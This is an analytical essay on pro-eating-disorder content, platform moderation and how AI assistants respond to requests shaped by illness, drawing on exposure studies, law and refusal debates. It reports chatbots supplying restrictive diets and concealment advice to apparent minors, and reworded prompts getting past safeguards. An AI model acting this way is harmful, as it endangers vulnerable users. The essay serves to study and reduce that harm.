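# What moderating pro-eating-disorder content teaches AI assistants about requests driven by illness

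## Eating disorders, pro-ana communities and requests shaped by illness

Eating disorders are mental illnesses that disturb how a person eats and, in most cases, how they see their own body. Some people who have one look online for help maintaining it, such as a stricter diet, ways to hide it from relatives, or the company of others who want the same thing. Internet companies have been removing such material since about 2001. AI assistants now receive direct requests for the same help, and people disagree about how they should respond. An assistant could refuse, answer as it would answer any other adult, or withhold the requested help but keep talking with the person. The platforms' experience is only partly relevant to that choice, because a platform and an assistant do different jobs.

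### The disorders

Anorexia nervosa is the best-known eating disorder. Brennan, Illingworth and colleagues (2023), in *Medical instability in typical and atypical adolescent anorexia nervosa*, set out its three criteria in DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. The person eats too little for their body's needs and reaches a significantly low weight. They intensely fear gaining weight. They also misperceive their weight or shape, judge themselves unduly by it, or deny that their low weight is serious.

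People with bulimia nervosa binge, which means eating an unusually large amount while feeling they have lost control, and then try to compensate, for instance by purging. People with binge eating disorder binge without regularly trying to compensate. The US National Institute of Mental Health's *Eating Disorders Handout* (2024) also lists a fourth common diagnosis, avoidant/restrictive food intake disorder, in which people eat too little for reasons unrelated to weight or shape. "Disordered eating" is a broader term for harmful eating, exercise or weight control, whether or not the person meets the criteria for a diagnosis.

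Between 2% and 5% of people have an eating disorder at some point in their lives, according to *Eating Disorders* (2025), a review in the medical journal JAMA. *Eating Disorder Prevalence Has Soared Globally Since 1990* (2026), an October report in Psychiatric News, gives the newest estimate of how many people are ill at any one time. In 2023, 18.1 million people had bulimia (14.2 million) or anorexia (3.9 million), and 41% of them were aged 10 to 24. The total had risen 71% since 1990, while the world's population grew by about half.

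That estimate excludes binge eating disorder and the "other specified" diagnoses that clinicians give to patients who miss a criterion. Santomauro, Melen and colleagues (2021), in *The hidden burden of eating disorders*, describe both groups as more prevalent than anorexia and bulimia. Bodywhys, an Irish eating disorder charity, quotes that study's figures as 17.3 million and 24.6 million. Adding these to the earlier estimate gives about 60 million, though the three numbers come from different years.

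Anorexia is the deadliest eating disorder. Researchers usually express the risk as a standardised mortality ratio, which is the number of deaths among patients divided by the number expected among people of the same age and sex. Krug and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analysis of mortality rates in eating disorders*, put the ratio at 5.21 for anorexia, 2.20 for bulimia and 1.46 for binge eating disorder, though the last figure is based on only three estimates. Lai, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Mortality in Patients With Anorexia Nervosa*, objected that this analysis counted some patients twice and mixed in a different measure of risk. They pooled 22 studies and found a similar ratio for anorexia, 5.06. Suicide accounted for 21% of the deaths and heart problems for 19%. Most of the studies followed patients at specialist clinics, who are probably sicker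 than people with anorexia in general.

A larger analysis, *All-cause and cause-specific mortality risk in individuals with eating disorders* (2026), pooled 83 studies with more than 300,000 patients across all diagnoses. Patients died by suicide at more than eight times the rate of the general population. The analysis found no significant increase in overall mortality for binge eating disorder.

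### Why a patient may want to stay ill

People with anorexia often want to keep their symptoms, unlike people with most illnesses. Psychiatrists call such symptoms ego-syntonic, meaning that the patient feels them as part of the self. These patients see no illness to treat, and *Externalizing your eating disorder*, an interview study, points out that accepting treatment can feel like giving up part of who they are.

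Gregertsen, Mandy and Serpell (2017), in *The Egosyntonic Nature of Anorexia*, reviewed the research on what patients value in anorexia. In one study, 18 patients each wrote two letters to their anorexia, one to it as a friend and one to it as an enemy. In another, Norwegian researchers interviewed 18 women. Both groups said the illness gave them security and control and kept painful feelings away. They also said it gave them strength and confidence, and let them show others a distress they could not put into words. Attractiveness mattered a great deal to some of the letter writers, but others never mentioned it.

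In the "enemy" letters, the same people wrote that they felt cheated by the illness, were tired of thinking about food and had lost friends to it. Some who valued anorexia because it dulled their emotions also complained that it had stifled their emotional life. In another study, researchers recruited 14 people through pro-anorexia websites, all of whom wanted to keep their eating disorder, yet one spoke of wanting to recover and not wanting to recover in a single sentence. Gregertsen and colleagues caution that people who seek out such sites may hold unusually favourable views of the illness, but the participants' answers overlapped with those of patients in clinics.

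In the review, patients who were seriously considering change named more drawbacks of anorexia than patients who were not, but they endorsed its benefits just as strongly. Among 233 women with anorexia, those who believed more firmly in its benefits had more severe symptoms, while belief in its drawbacks was not associated with severity. A very ill person may therefore know the dangers well. Gregertsen and colleagues suggest that patients can know the consequences without feeling that these apply to them, which would explain why replying with a list of medical risks so often changes nothing.

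Nearly all of this evidence concerns anorexia, and it does not fit every patient with anorexia. *Rethinking crossover and recovery in eating disorders* cites some patients who feel the disorder as something alien inside them and others who see it as an identity. It also reports that some people value bingeing too, as a release after long restriction or a response to emotional pain.

The women in the studies above organised their days by strict schedules and food rules, which made them feel safer. In *Your mind doesn't have room for anything else*, another interview study, participants with anorexia often described themselves as inflexible by nature and said that the illness had made them more so. For *From Symptoms to Systems*, Winecoff and Klyman (2025) interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates about the risks of generative AI. One interviewee warned that people with anorexia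 may read ordinary information about diet or exercise as a set of rules. When an assistant offers a figure as a rough average, they can take it as a limit.

Patients also hide the illness, partly out of shame and partly to carry on without interference. Few people with anorexia seek treatment on their own initiative, and friends or relatives usually bring them to it. Someone who hides the symptoms well therefore closes off the most likely route to care, so a request for help with secrecy is serious even when it doesn't mention food.

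Many people with eating disorders do not look ill. A patient can lose a great deal of weight, meet every other criterion for anorexia, and still weigh a normal amount or more, which DSM-5 calls atypical anorexia nervosa. Despite its name, it is more common than low-weight anorexia and comparably severe, according to *Weight Stigma in the Development, Maintenance, and Treatment of Eating Disorders*. Brennan and colleagues reviewed nine studies with 2,331 young patients and found that between 29% and 42% needed hospital care for medical instability without being underweight. A slow heart rate was associated with greater weight loss, but not significantly with how underweight the patient was. Very low weight still carried its own dangers. The reviewers could pool data from only three of the nine studies.

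*The impact of weight and race on perceptions of anorexia nervosa* reports that clinicians identify atypical anorexia less often than typical anorexia and treat it less urgently. Many US insurers still decide coverage by body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height. Sharon Maxwell, an educator and activist whom Winecoff and Klyman interviewed, went 19 years without a diagnosis and nearly died. So a user who gives an ordinary weight and asks how to lose some of it may still be ill.

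### Pro-ana communities

Pro-ana (short for pro-anorexia) communities formed in the late 1990s on personal homepages, forums and chat rooms, and later moved to social media. Pro-eating-disorder content is material that presents an eating disorder as a choice or an achievement, or helps people keep it up. Much of it is thinspiration, which is images or text meant to motivate extreme thinness. Members also post accounts of what they eat in a day and advice on sustaining and hiding the disorder. Some agree to write each other cruel comments as motivation to lose weight.

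Most members of pro-eating-disorder communities are apparently not recruiting, despite what the word "pro" suggests. Gerrard's *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* lists what the term means to the people who adopt it. Some use it to refuse to be defined by medicine or to reject stigma. Others want to find people like themselves or make a place where they can support each other. Gerrard reports that only a minority use it to urge harmful behaviour on others, but gives no count.

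Support for recovery and encouragement of the disorder often appear under the same post. One of the clinicians in Winecoff and Klyman's study recalled an influencer who refused treatment for anorexia and grew steadily sicker in public. Some followers begged her to get help while others praised her weight loss. She died of the illness. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Studies* describes Munmun De Choudhury's research on Tumblr, a blogging site. She found that recovery groups often deliberately used the same keywords as pro-ana groups to reach those groups' members, so a keyword filter will catch both.

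The platforms' own software also mixes pro-eating-disorder posts with other material. When Gerrard searched the image-sharing site Pinterest for thinspiration and opened a result, the site recommended fitness tips and guides to spotting the signs of anorexia next to posts urging readers not to eat.

Yahoo and other web hosts took down pro-ana sites in 2001. In 2012, Tumblr, Pinterest and Instagram issued rules against promoting eating disorders after an exposé in the Huffington Post. Instagram also blocked searches for some hashtags, but users soon respelled them. Pinterest banned weight-loss advertising in 2021, TikTok extended its rules from eating disorders to disordered eating in 2022, and Britain's Online Safety Act put legal duties on platforms in 2023. Also in 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, shut down its chatbot Tessa because it had begun to give weight-loss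 advice. In 2024, journalists reported that Character.AI, a service on which users create chatbots with personalities, was hosting bots that acted as eating disorder coaches.

### What the user reveals and what the user asks for

A post in a pro-ana forum can be read in the context of the forum, but a message to an assistant may be only one line long, so it helps to be exact about what that line contains. *Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026) splits each message into the context, which is whatever users disclose or imply about themselves or their situation, and the request, which is what they want the assistant to do. Either part can be ordinary or risky, which makes four combinations. The researchers wrote 11,712 test prompts across these combinations so that they could vary one part while holding the other fixed. The examples below are invented.

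| Context | Request | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | "I'm cooking for one this week. What are some easy dinners?" |
| Ordinary | Restrictive | "I have a wedding in June. Plan me a day with as little food as possible." |
| Discloses an illness | Ordinary | "I'm in treatment for bulimia. What could I order at an Italian restaurant?" |
| Discloses an illness | Restrictive | "I have anorexia. Plan a day of meals that stays under my limit and that my mother won't question." |

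An illness-driven request is one in which the disorder sets the conditions for the answer, such as a calorie ceiling, a target weight or secrecy from family. The same person, when well, would probably not make the request on those terms. In the last example, the conditions are the limit and the secrecy from her mother. Without them, the woman would simply be asking for a day's meals, which she might also do in good health, so the sign of illness is the conditions rather than the subject of food.

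This definition depends on a fact about the person that no message fully reveals, so the four combinations can suggest illness but not prove it. Someone with undisclosed anorexia could have written the second example, and so could someone who has never had an eating disorder and is about to try a foolish diet. The third could come from a patient practising for a meal that her therapist has asked her to eat, or it could be a search for permission. Pucci and colleagues treat permission-seeking as a separate category, with prompts such as a person with anorexia asking whether they can eat butter. The question looks ordinary, but a bare yes or no adds to the person's already excessive rules about eating.

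Brittany Matheson, a psychologist at Stanford, told Winecoff and Klyman that a doughnut may be a poor breakfast for someone with diabetes and the healthiest available choice for someone with anorexia. The right answer depends on context, and most users give very little. People who hide an illness from their families will probably hide it from a chatbot too, and some users do not know they are ill.

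### How an assistant differs from a platform

A platform judges posts that someone else has already finished. This is hard because a post's meaning can depend on a detail. Pinterest's guidelines once gave an example of an image that was acceptable because it focused on nutrition and fitness. Gerrard asks how much of that reasoning would hold if the caption were removed and only the slender body remained. The moderator can only leave the post up, take it down, make it harder to find, or attach a message.

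Because an assistant writes the content itself, it can answer part of a request, change a parameter, or ask a question first. A moderator looking at a photograph has none of these options. The assistant's responsibility is also more direct. A platform that overlooks a starvation diet has failed to remove someone else's words, whereas an assistant that complies has written the diet to the user's specification. An assistant's refusal doesn't delete anyone's diary or silence their account of being ill, but it may still leave a person without help.

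Posts and private chats also differ in audience. Many people see a post, and much of the case for removing it is that it might harm strangers who come across it. That argument mostly doesn't apply to a private chat, which has one reader, who asked for the text. The remaining concern is harm to that person, and adults usually claim the right to decide for themselves about harm of that kind. Much of the dispute over what assistants should do is about whether this claim is weaker when an illness shapes the request.

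When someone asks an AI assistant, no follower is there to beg them to get help, and no relative or moderator will come across the exchange. Winecoff and Klyman argue that an assistant can feel more private than a pro-ana forum, which weakens the shame that might have stopped someone from asking. Replies tailored to one user's tone and wishes, at any hour and in any quantity, may also be more persuasive than a stranger's post. Winecoff and Klyman see a benefit in the same conditions, because a person may tell a chatbot about a worry they would not take to a parent or a doctor, and so come to recognise a symptom. In a ten-day field study they cite, users of a chatbot built for managing eating disorders valued being able to talk without judgement. Those users also trusted it highly, and it sometimes reinforced their focus on weight or supported their dieting. Apart from studies like this one,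 the argument rests on expert judgement, and Winecoff and Klyman did not measure how often assistants have any of these effects.

Platforms and assistants overlap in places. Users can post what an assistant wrote for them, and pro-eating-disorder communities already use AI tools. Each coaching bot on Character.AI had a public name and description, which the company could review like any post, but the bot also wrote something new for every person who opened a chat.

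## The case for removing the content and refusing the request

Eating disorder charities, child-safety regulators and many clinicians want platforms to take down pro-eating-disorder content. They argue that the material makes people more ill, and that people with eating disorders cannot weigh it freely because the illness shapes what they want from it. If both claims are right, a company that knows this and supplies the material anyway takes part in the harm. By the same reasoning, an AI assistant should refuse requests for such material.

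The British charity Beat surveyed people who had experienced an eating disorder, and 91% had come across content that was harmful to them because of their disorder. Respondents described being "bombarded", and the word "fuel" appeared 13 times in their answers. People who answer a charity's survey may have had worse experiences than most, so the true share could be lower. In *Eating disorders and social media*, Beat says that social media would not cause an eating disorder on its own, but that dangerous content can contribute to one developing or getting worse.

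The claim about freedom draws on the fact that anorexia is ego-syntonic, meaning that patients can see the illness as part of themselves. Those who want to keep it look for whatever helps them do so, and clinicians regard this search as a symptom. S. Bryn Austin, who directs a Harvard programme on preventing eating disorders, told BuzzFeed in 2021 that evading care is a "hallmark" of these illnesses. Jason Nagata, a paediatrician in San Francisco, described teenagers in hospital who used their phones to find patients in nearby rooms and swap advice on deceiving staff.

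None of this makes patients incompetent in general. A woman with anorexia may run a company well and still be unable to treat advice on eating less as one option among several. Instagram was showing a warning before some search results and letting users click past it. In *Instagram and the Regulation of Eating Disorder Communities*, Ní Chéileachair argues that this will rarely stop people who went looking for the material, since their illness already insulates them from ordinary ideas about health. If she is right, platforms have a reason to remove the material rather than put a warning on it.

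Critics have accused pro-eating-disorder sites of complicity since the sites first appeared. Setnick (2007), in *Web of Controversy*, quotes critics who called them "accomplices to suicide" and founders who called them "supportive havens". She also gives the obvious reply to the critics, that few of the sites had original content and much of it was available elsewhere, including on ordinary weight-loss sites. If a reader can quickly find the same advice elsewhere, removing one copy may prevent no harm.

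Defenders of removal can argue that even a minute's extra effort deters some casual or ambivalent readers, and that someone can be complicit in a harm that would have happened anyway. Most people think a bartender is right to refuse a drunk man another drink, even when the bartender knows there is another bar across the street.

A company that only stores a pro-eating-disorder page can say it didn't know the page was there, but that excuse is weaker when the company's own software recommends the page. In 2021 two watchdog groups, Reset Tech and the Tech Transparency Project, opened an Instagram account for an invented 29-year-old woman, published six thinspiration posts on it and followed one influencer. BuzzFeed reported that Instagram soon suggested similar accounts, and that the account received unsolicited messages from a weight-loss "coach" and an invitation to a pro-anorexia group chat.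 One test account cannot show how often this happens.

How serious any of this is depends on how much harm the material does.

### Experiments on exposure

In the best-known experiment, Anna Bardone-Cone and Kamila Cass, of the University of Missouri, looked at more than 300 pro-anorexia sites and then built a typical one, with a creed, advice on maintaining and hiding the illness, a message board and a gallery of thinspiration. They randomly assigned 235 female undergraduates to spend 25 minutes on one of three sites. According to Eating Disorders Review's *Pondering Pro-Anorexia Websites* (2007), 84 women saw the pro-anorexia site, 76 saw a fashion site with average-sized models, and 75 saw a site about home décor.

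Bardone-Cone and Cass (2007), in *What does viewing a pro-anorexia website do?*, found that women who had seen a pro-anorexia site were in a worse mood afterwards than women who had seen other sites. They had lower social self-esteem, felt less confident about their appearance and saw themselves as heavier. They also thought they were more likely to exercise and think about their weight in the near future. Because the sites were assigned at random, the pro-anorexia site probably caused these differences. A fashion site that also showed women's bodies had a weaker effect, so the way the pro-anorexia site presented those bodies seems to have mattered.

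The experiment measured feelings and expectations, but not whether the women later exercised more or ate less. Bardone-Cone and Cass also looked for traits that made some women react more strongly than others, and found little evidence of any. The case for removal relies on the idea that vulnerable people suffer most. This result counts against that idea but doesn't refute it, because a sample of undergraduates may include few women who are seriously ill.

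In *Impact of exposure to pro-eating disorder websites on eating behaviour*, Jett, LaPorte and Wanchisn (2010) had female students spend an hour and a half on pro-eating-disorder sites, on sites about healthy eating and exercise, or on tourism sites. The students all had a body mass index above 18 and no history of an eating disorder, and they all kept food diaries. In the pro-eating-disorder group, weekly calorie intake fell by about a fifth. The women said they had used techniques from the sites to eat less, and the changes lasted for three weeks after the study ended.

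This is the strongest evidence that the content changes behaviour, but it comes from very few people. *Pro eating disorder website viewings encourage dangerous calorie drop in college*, a Newswise release from the researchers' university, reports that 73 of the 90 students who started the study finished it, and only 25 of those were in the pro-eating-disorder group. Of the 25, 21 ate less. The women recorded their own meals, and after 90 minutes on such sites some could have guessed what the researchers expected to see. The drop of a fifth also compares the group only with its own earlier diaries. It would be fairer to compare that drop with the change in the other two groups, because keeping a food diary can itself change how a person eats.

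LaPorte argued in the release that a vulnerable teenager who spends hours on these sites would be affected far more than healthy students were. That is plausible, but no ethics board would let researchers test it by showing the sites to patients. Jett and colleagues had to counsel even their healthy participants afterwards. Someone who has been ill for years might instead be affected less than the students, since they may already know most of what a pro-ana site offers.

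Newer experiments use TikTok videos. In *#ForYou?* (2024), Blackburn and Hogg showed young women either pro-anorexia videos or neutral ones. PsyPost's *The disturbing impact of exposure to 8 minutes of TikTok videos* reports that the women who watched pro-anorexia videos became less satisfied with their bodies and more inclined to accept society's standards of beauty. Those who watched neutral videos also became less satisfied with their bodies, so some of the effect may come from TikTok in general, or from answering questions about one's body twice in a short time.

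*A Meta-Analysis Examining the Influence of Pro-Eating Disorder Websites on Body Image* (Rodgers, Lowy and colleagues, 2016) pooled nine studies of exposure to these websites. It reported each result as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Outcome | Studies | *d* | *p* |
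|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfaction with one's body | 5 | 0.41 | 0.003 |
| Dieting | 6 | 0.68 | below 0.001 |
| Negative mood | 3 | 1.00 | below 0.001 |
| Bulimic symptoms | 4 | 0.22 | 0.73 |

Rodgers and colleagues report no effect on bulimic symptoms, but the four studies could have missed a large one, because an estimate of 0.22 with a *p*-value of 0.73 implies a margin of error of more than one unit of *d* in either direction. The estimate for mood is the largest, but it comes from only three studies. Rodgers and colleagues concluded that the sites need enforceable regulation. Their results support the claim that exposure does harm, but don't show whether regulation reduces exposure.

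### Patients and their feeds

Experiments on healthy students can't show what happens to people who are already ill. Wilson and colleagues (2006) surveyed 76 adolescent patients and 106 parents about the use of eating disorder websites. HealthDay's *Eating disorder patients visit pro disorder web sites* reports that 35.5% of the patients had visited pro-eating-disorder sites, and that 96% of those visitors had learned new ways to lose weight or purge. However, 46% of the patients who had visited recovery sites had also learned new techniques there.

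The patients who visited pro-eating-disorder sites had been ill for longer and spent less time on schoolwork. Patients who used either kind of site had been in hospital more often. A longer illness gives a person more time and reason to find the sites, so these findings don't show that the sites prolong the illness. Wilson and colleagues found no association with other health outcomes. They wrote only that using the sites "may" reduce quality of life and lead adolescents to take up new disordered behaviours. The whole sample included only about 27 visitors, too few to support a much stronger claim.

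In the 2000s a person had to look for a pro-ana site. TikTok delivers the videos unasked, and the company's records show which videos each user received. *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders, most of them with anorexia, and 49 healthy people. According to the results quoted in *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, the feeds of people with eating disorders contained 146% more videos focused on appearance than the feeds of healthy people, 142% more exercise videos, 335% more dieting videos and 4,343% more "toxic" eating disorder videos, the kind closest to pro-ana. The last figure means about 44 times as many, although a ratio that large usually means that the healthy group saw almost none. People whose feeds favoured these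 videos more strongly had more severe symptoms.

People with eating disorders were only slightly more likely than people without them to "like" dieting videos, and the two groups spent about the same amount of time on TikTok. Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026), in *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, a review of the research on the platform, suggest that the algorithm responds mainly to passive signals such as how long someone watches. A patient who can't look away from dieting videos will get more of them, even if they never "like" one.

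This supports the charge that the platform takes part, but it also makes the harm harder to establish. If the algorithm responds to the illness, sicker people will have worse feeds even if the videos do nothing to them. Following people over time could separate the two explanations, but the few attempts have been weak. Griffiths and colleagues describe a study of 229 Belgian girls over about nine months in which TikTok use did not predict later body image, but the sample was too small to detect modest changes within each girl. Another study followed 252 female students for nine weeks and found that those who began with more disordered eating later engaged more with restrictive videos. That fits the view that illness shapes the feed, though the method could not separate changes within a student from differences between students. The reviewers say it remains unclear whether sustained TikTok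 use makes eating disorders worse.

Meta, which owns Instagram, ran into the same problem in its own research. Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, a Reuters story, describes an internal study of 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–2024 school year. For the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, 10.5% of what they saw judged or displayed bodies or related to disordered eating, compared with 3.3% for the others. Meta's researchers wrote that they could not tell whether the content caused the teenagers' unhappiness, because unhappy teenagers might be seeking it out.

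Instagram's rules allowed most of that material. Meta's existing tools for finding rule-breaking posts missed 98.5% of the content the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. So a platform could remove every openly pro-ana post and still leave a vulnerable teenager with a feed full of thin bodies and diets.

People who look for help with an eating disorder can still be shown content that promotes one. In *'Falling down the rabbit hole'* (Parnell, Hunt and colleagues, 2025), 17 young British adults with experience of disordered eating described receiving large amounts of eating disorder content on TikTok. Some had watched one recovery video and then received a run of harmful ones. *Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026) found that, among 42 patients, those who received the most recovery videos also received the most pro-eating-disorder videos. The correlation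 was 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match, and 0.81 after adjusting for how much TikTok each person watched. In Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people*, 31 adults with current or past eating disorders said the apps kept steering them towards diet content but also led them to support.

*Fitspiration, Thinspiration, Body Positivity, and Body Neutrality Contents on Image‐Based Social Media* (Schönhals, Lalk and Vocks, 2026) came closest to observing harm in daily life. For a week, 62 women with anorexia or bulimia and 81 women without an eating disorder filled in a short questionnaire on their phones after using social media. The women with eating disorders saw thinspiration in 32% of their sessions, compared with 13% for the others. To assess harm, the study compared each woman with herself, so lasting differences between ill and healthy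 women could not produce the result.

After seeing thinspiration, women in both groups were sadder, less satisfied with their bodies and lower in self-esteem, and self-esteem fell further in the women who were ill. But the women did not report more restrictive eating on days when they saw more of it. This seems to conflict with the result of Jett and colleagues, though differences between the two studies might explain it. Schönhals and colleagues asked each evening whether a woman had restricted at all, and someone with anorexia may answer yes every day whatever she has seen. Their participants had also mostly looked at pictures, whereas the students in the earlier study had spent 90 minutes on sites full of instructions.

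There is good evidence that pro-eating-disorder content temporarily makes young women feel worse about themselves, whether or not they are ill. There is weaker evidence that it changes what they eat, and no study has shown that it causes an eating disorder or prolongs one. Supporters of removal can reply that nobody could run the decisive experiment, and that anorexia kills too many people for regulators to wait for one.

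### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly accepted the argument for children but not for adults. Britain's Online Safety Act lists content that "encourages, promotes or provides instructions for an eating disorder" among the kinds most harmful to children, alongside pornography and material that promotes suicide or self-harm. Since July 2025, services that children are likely to use have had to keep this content away from them, and those that permit it must check their users' ages. Ofcom, the regulator, directs platforms in its codes to keep such posts out of children's recommended feeds, and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Adults may still legally read and publish most of this material, and the Act requires only that the largest platforms offer them tools for seeing less of it.

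The Act fits chatbots awkwardly because Parliament designed it for search engines and for services where people see each other's posts. Ofcom told companies in November 2024 that the Act covers chatbots that users make and share, as on Character.AI, and chatbots that search the web. A chatbot that only talks to one person at a time, without user-made bots or web search, can fall outside it. In February 2026 the British government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Most pro-eating-disorder content is legal, so that change alone would not require an assistant to refuse a request for a starvation diet.

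Australian industry codes that took effect in March 2026 apply to AI companion chatbots as well as to social media. They require companies to protect children from material that promotes disordered eating, along with sexual content and material about suicide and self-harm. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, can seek penalties of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm but does not mention eating disorders.

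France came close to making it a crime for anyone to promote extreme thinness. In 2015 its lower house approved a ban that, as Ní Chéileachair describes it, carried a year in prison and a fine of up to €10,000. The health law that France enacted in January 2016 regulated underweight models and retouched photographs but left out the new offence. Many of the people who write pro-ana posts are ill themselves, so prosecutors enforcing a criminal ban would have been charging patients, a problem that rules for companies avoid.

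### A plan made to order

A pro-anorexia post is written for a general audience, so a reader has to adapt its advice to her own kitchen, budget and family. An assistant can build a restrictive eating plan around the food in her house and the hours when her parents are home, then revise it when she finds it too hard or too easy. People who favour refusal therefore think the case for refusing these requests is stronger than the case for removing the posts.

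Allen Frances, a psychiatrist who led the work on an earlier edition of the DSM, and a co-author make this case in *Chatbots Are Dangerous for Eating Disorders* (Psychiatric Times, 2025). They call chatbots "unwitting collaborators" because a companion that is always available and agreeable will validate a patient's distorted ideas. They also worry about how much patients trust chatbots. In the ten-day field study of a chatbot for people with eating disorders, the 26 patients received many inappropriate or incorrect replies, and none of them questioned any of the mistakes. A patient who receives a dangerous plan from an assistant may not question it either.

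Only some of the research on exposure applies to assistants. Schönhals and colleagues found that women felt worse after thinspiration largely because they compared themselves with the bodies they saw, and a written meal plan shows no bodies. The evidence about instructions does apply. Students in Jett and colleagues' experiment used techniques they had read about, and Wilson and colleagues found that nearly all the patients who reported visiting pro-eating-disorder sites had learned new techniques there. Bardone-Cone and Cass suggested testing whether pictures combined with tips and chat do more harm than pictures alone. The answer would help a great deal here, because an assistant mostly supplies the tips and the chat.

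In 2023 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning group based in Britain and the United States, put 180 prompts about eating disorders to three chatbots and three image generators, and judged 41% of the responses harmful. The chatbots gave harmful answers to 23% of plain requests and the image generators to 32%. When the group worded its requests to defeat the chatbots' safeguards, the chatbots' rate rose to 67%. Psychiatric Times reports the result as 32% to 41% "of bot responses", which mixes the figure for image generators with the overall average.

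Google replied that its chatbot, Bard, was experimental and that users should check its answers and consult professionals about health. Snap, whose chatbot My AI had declined all the plain requests, said that getting past its protections took persistence and did not reflect how people used it. Snap was right that the 67% describes a determined user, but it is fair to test for such users because patients with this illness work hard to get round the people trying to feed them.

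In August 2025 the group published a test of ChatGPT in which researchers posed as 13-year-olds. ChatGPT gave them restrictive diets for an invented girl who was unhappy with her body, and advice on hiding her eating habits from her family. The researchers then sent 60 prompts to the model repeatedly and judged 53% of 1,200 responses harmful. That figure also covers self-harm, suicide and drug use, so it is not a failure rate for eating disorders. OpenAI did not dispute particular findings and said it was working on better ways to detect distress and respond in sensitive situations.

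In October 2025 the group compared two OpenAI models on 120 prompts covering the same subjects. GPT-5 gave 63 harmful answers and the older GPT-4o gave 52. The group presented this as a step backwards, though a gap of 11 in 120 could easily be chance. OpenAI objected that the group had used its developer interface, which lacks some of ChatGPT's safeguards, and that the company had made improvements since. Newer models have replaced all of those the group tested, so the percentages describe past products. The group, which campaigns for tighter regulation, wrote the prompts and decided what counted as harmful. Its tests do show that widely used assistants have given a user who appeared to be a child the kind of plan that platforms ban.

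In the 2023 test, 94% of the chatbots' harmful answers came with a warning that the advice could be dangerous or a suggestion to see a professional. Such an answer is a partial refusal, in which an assistant warns the user but supplies the requested advice anyway. Ní Chéileachair's objection to Instagram's warning screens applies with more force here, because the user doesn't even have to click past anything. On this view, an assistant should instead give a full refusal, which declines the request and supplies nothing the user could act on.

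An assistant that refuses in this way will sometimes refuse people who are well. Supporters can accept this because refusing a healthy person does much less harm than supplying the plan to someone who is ill. Suppose *p* is the chance that a request is illness-driven, *H* is the harm of supplying the plan to someone who is ill, and *C* is what a healthy person loses by not getting it. Refusing does more good than harm when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently, when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *H*). If the harm is 50 times the loss, an assistant should refuse whenever the chance of illness is above about 2%.

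The figure of 50 is only an illustration, but a healthy person loses little by going without a starvation diet, so the threshold for that request is bound to be low. The same reasoning does not justify refusing every question about losing weight. Many people who ask about ordinary weight loss have good medical reasons, which makes *C* larger, and the plan they want is less dangerous, which makes *H* smaller. The calculation therefore supports refusing particular features of a request, such as an extreme limit or secrecy from family, while still discussing food.

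The formula also assumes that refusing prevents the harm. A refusal doesn't protect an ill user who then gets the same plan from another assistant or a forum. The formula leaves out the harm of refusing a user who would otherwise have kept talking and mentioned the illness.

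## The case against refusal: peer support, harm reduction and adult choice

Opponents of refusal rely on three arguments and often fail to distinguish them. The first is that ill people need somewhere to talk to each other. The second is that care should make an illness less dangerous for people who are not ready to recover. The third is that a company should not decide what adults may know about food. These arguments support different policies. For example, a person could want platforms to leave pro-ana forums open without wanting an assistant to write anyone a starvation diet.

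### Peer support

Someone who hides an eating disorder from her family and doctors may have nobody to talk to about it except other people who are hiding one. If a company closes their forum, it may cut her off from the only people who know she is ill and could notice her getting worse and tell her to go to hospital.

Patients can have reasons not to tell their doctors about their symptoms. For *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion*, Tan, Stewart and colleagues (2010) interviewed 29 young women in England with current or recent anorexia. One said she had begun purging because her clinicians were making her gain weight too fast. She found it very hard to tell her psychiatrist, partly because she expected more restrictions if she did. Another wanted to be able to talk to people without their rushing to tell her what to eat. Nobody on a forum can put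 a member on a meal plan, so patients can speak there without that fear.

In their 2012 rules, platforms said they would distinguish accounts that promote eating disorders from those that build community or hold supportive conversations. Gerrard thinks the platforms misunderstood these communities, because so many posts are hard to place in either category. Antonio Casilli and colleagues, who mapped the links between pro-ana sites, warned that blocking can push members into more closed groups. Some people have also told interviewers that they lost support when platforms removed their posts.

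The claim that members have no one else to turn to is the argument's weak point. Gerrard explains why people join these spaces, but not what other support they have. Forum members may also praise weight loss that should alarm them.

The argument applies only in part to an assistant, which is not a peer and has no experience of the illness to share. Its refusal to write a diet also doesn't close a forum. But if the refusal ends the conversation, someone who has just mentioned her illness for the first time may not bring it up again. The assistant therefore has good reason to keep talking to her, though not to give her the diet.

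### Harm reduction

Harm reduction is care that lowers the danger of a behaviour without requiring the person to stop it first. It came out of addiction treatment in the 1980s, when clinicians recognised that supplying drugs under medical supervision could offset some of the damage of opioid use. In anorexia, it usually means that a patient and her clinicians agree on a weight below the healthy range, which still carries medical risk, and concentrate on improving her life.

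The ethical case for harm reduction is strongest for people with severe and long-standing anorexia. They may be 20% to 30% of everyone with the diagnosis, according to *Harm reduction in severe and long-standing Anorexia Nervosa*, a 2024 review. Many have gone through treatment several times without recovering. If such a patient will not accept full weight gain, her doctors may have to choose between forcing treatment on her and losing touch with her. Agreeing on a smaller goal could keep her seeing someone who can check her heart, and might build enough trust for her to try for more later. Bianchi, Stanley and Sutandar argue that harm reduction, which many people already accept for drug use, may be just as defensible for these patients in some circumstances.

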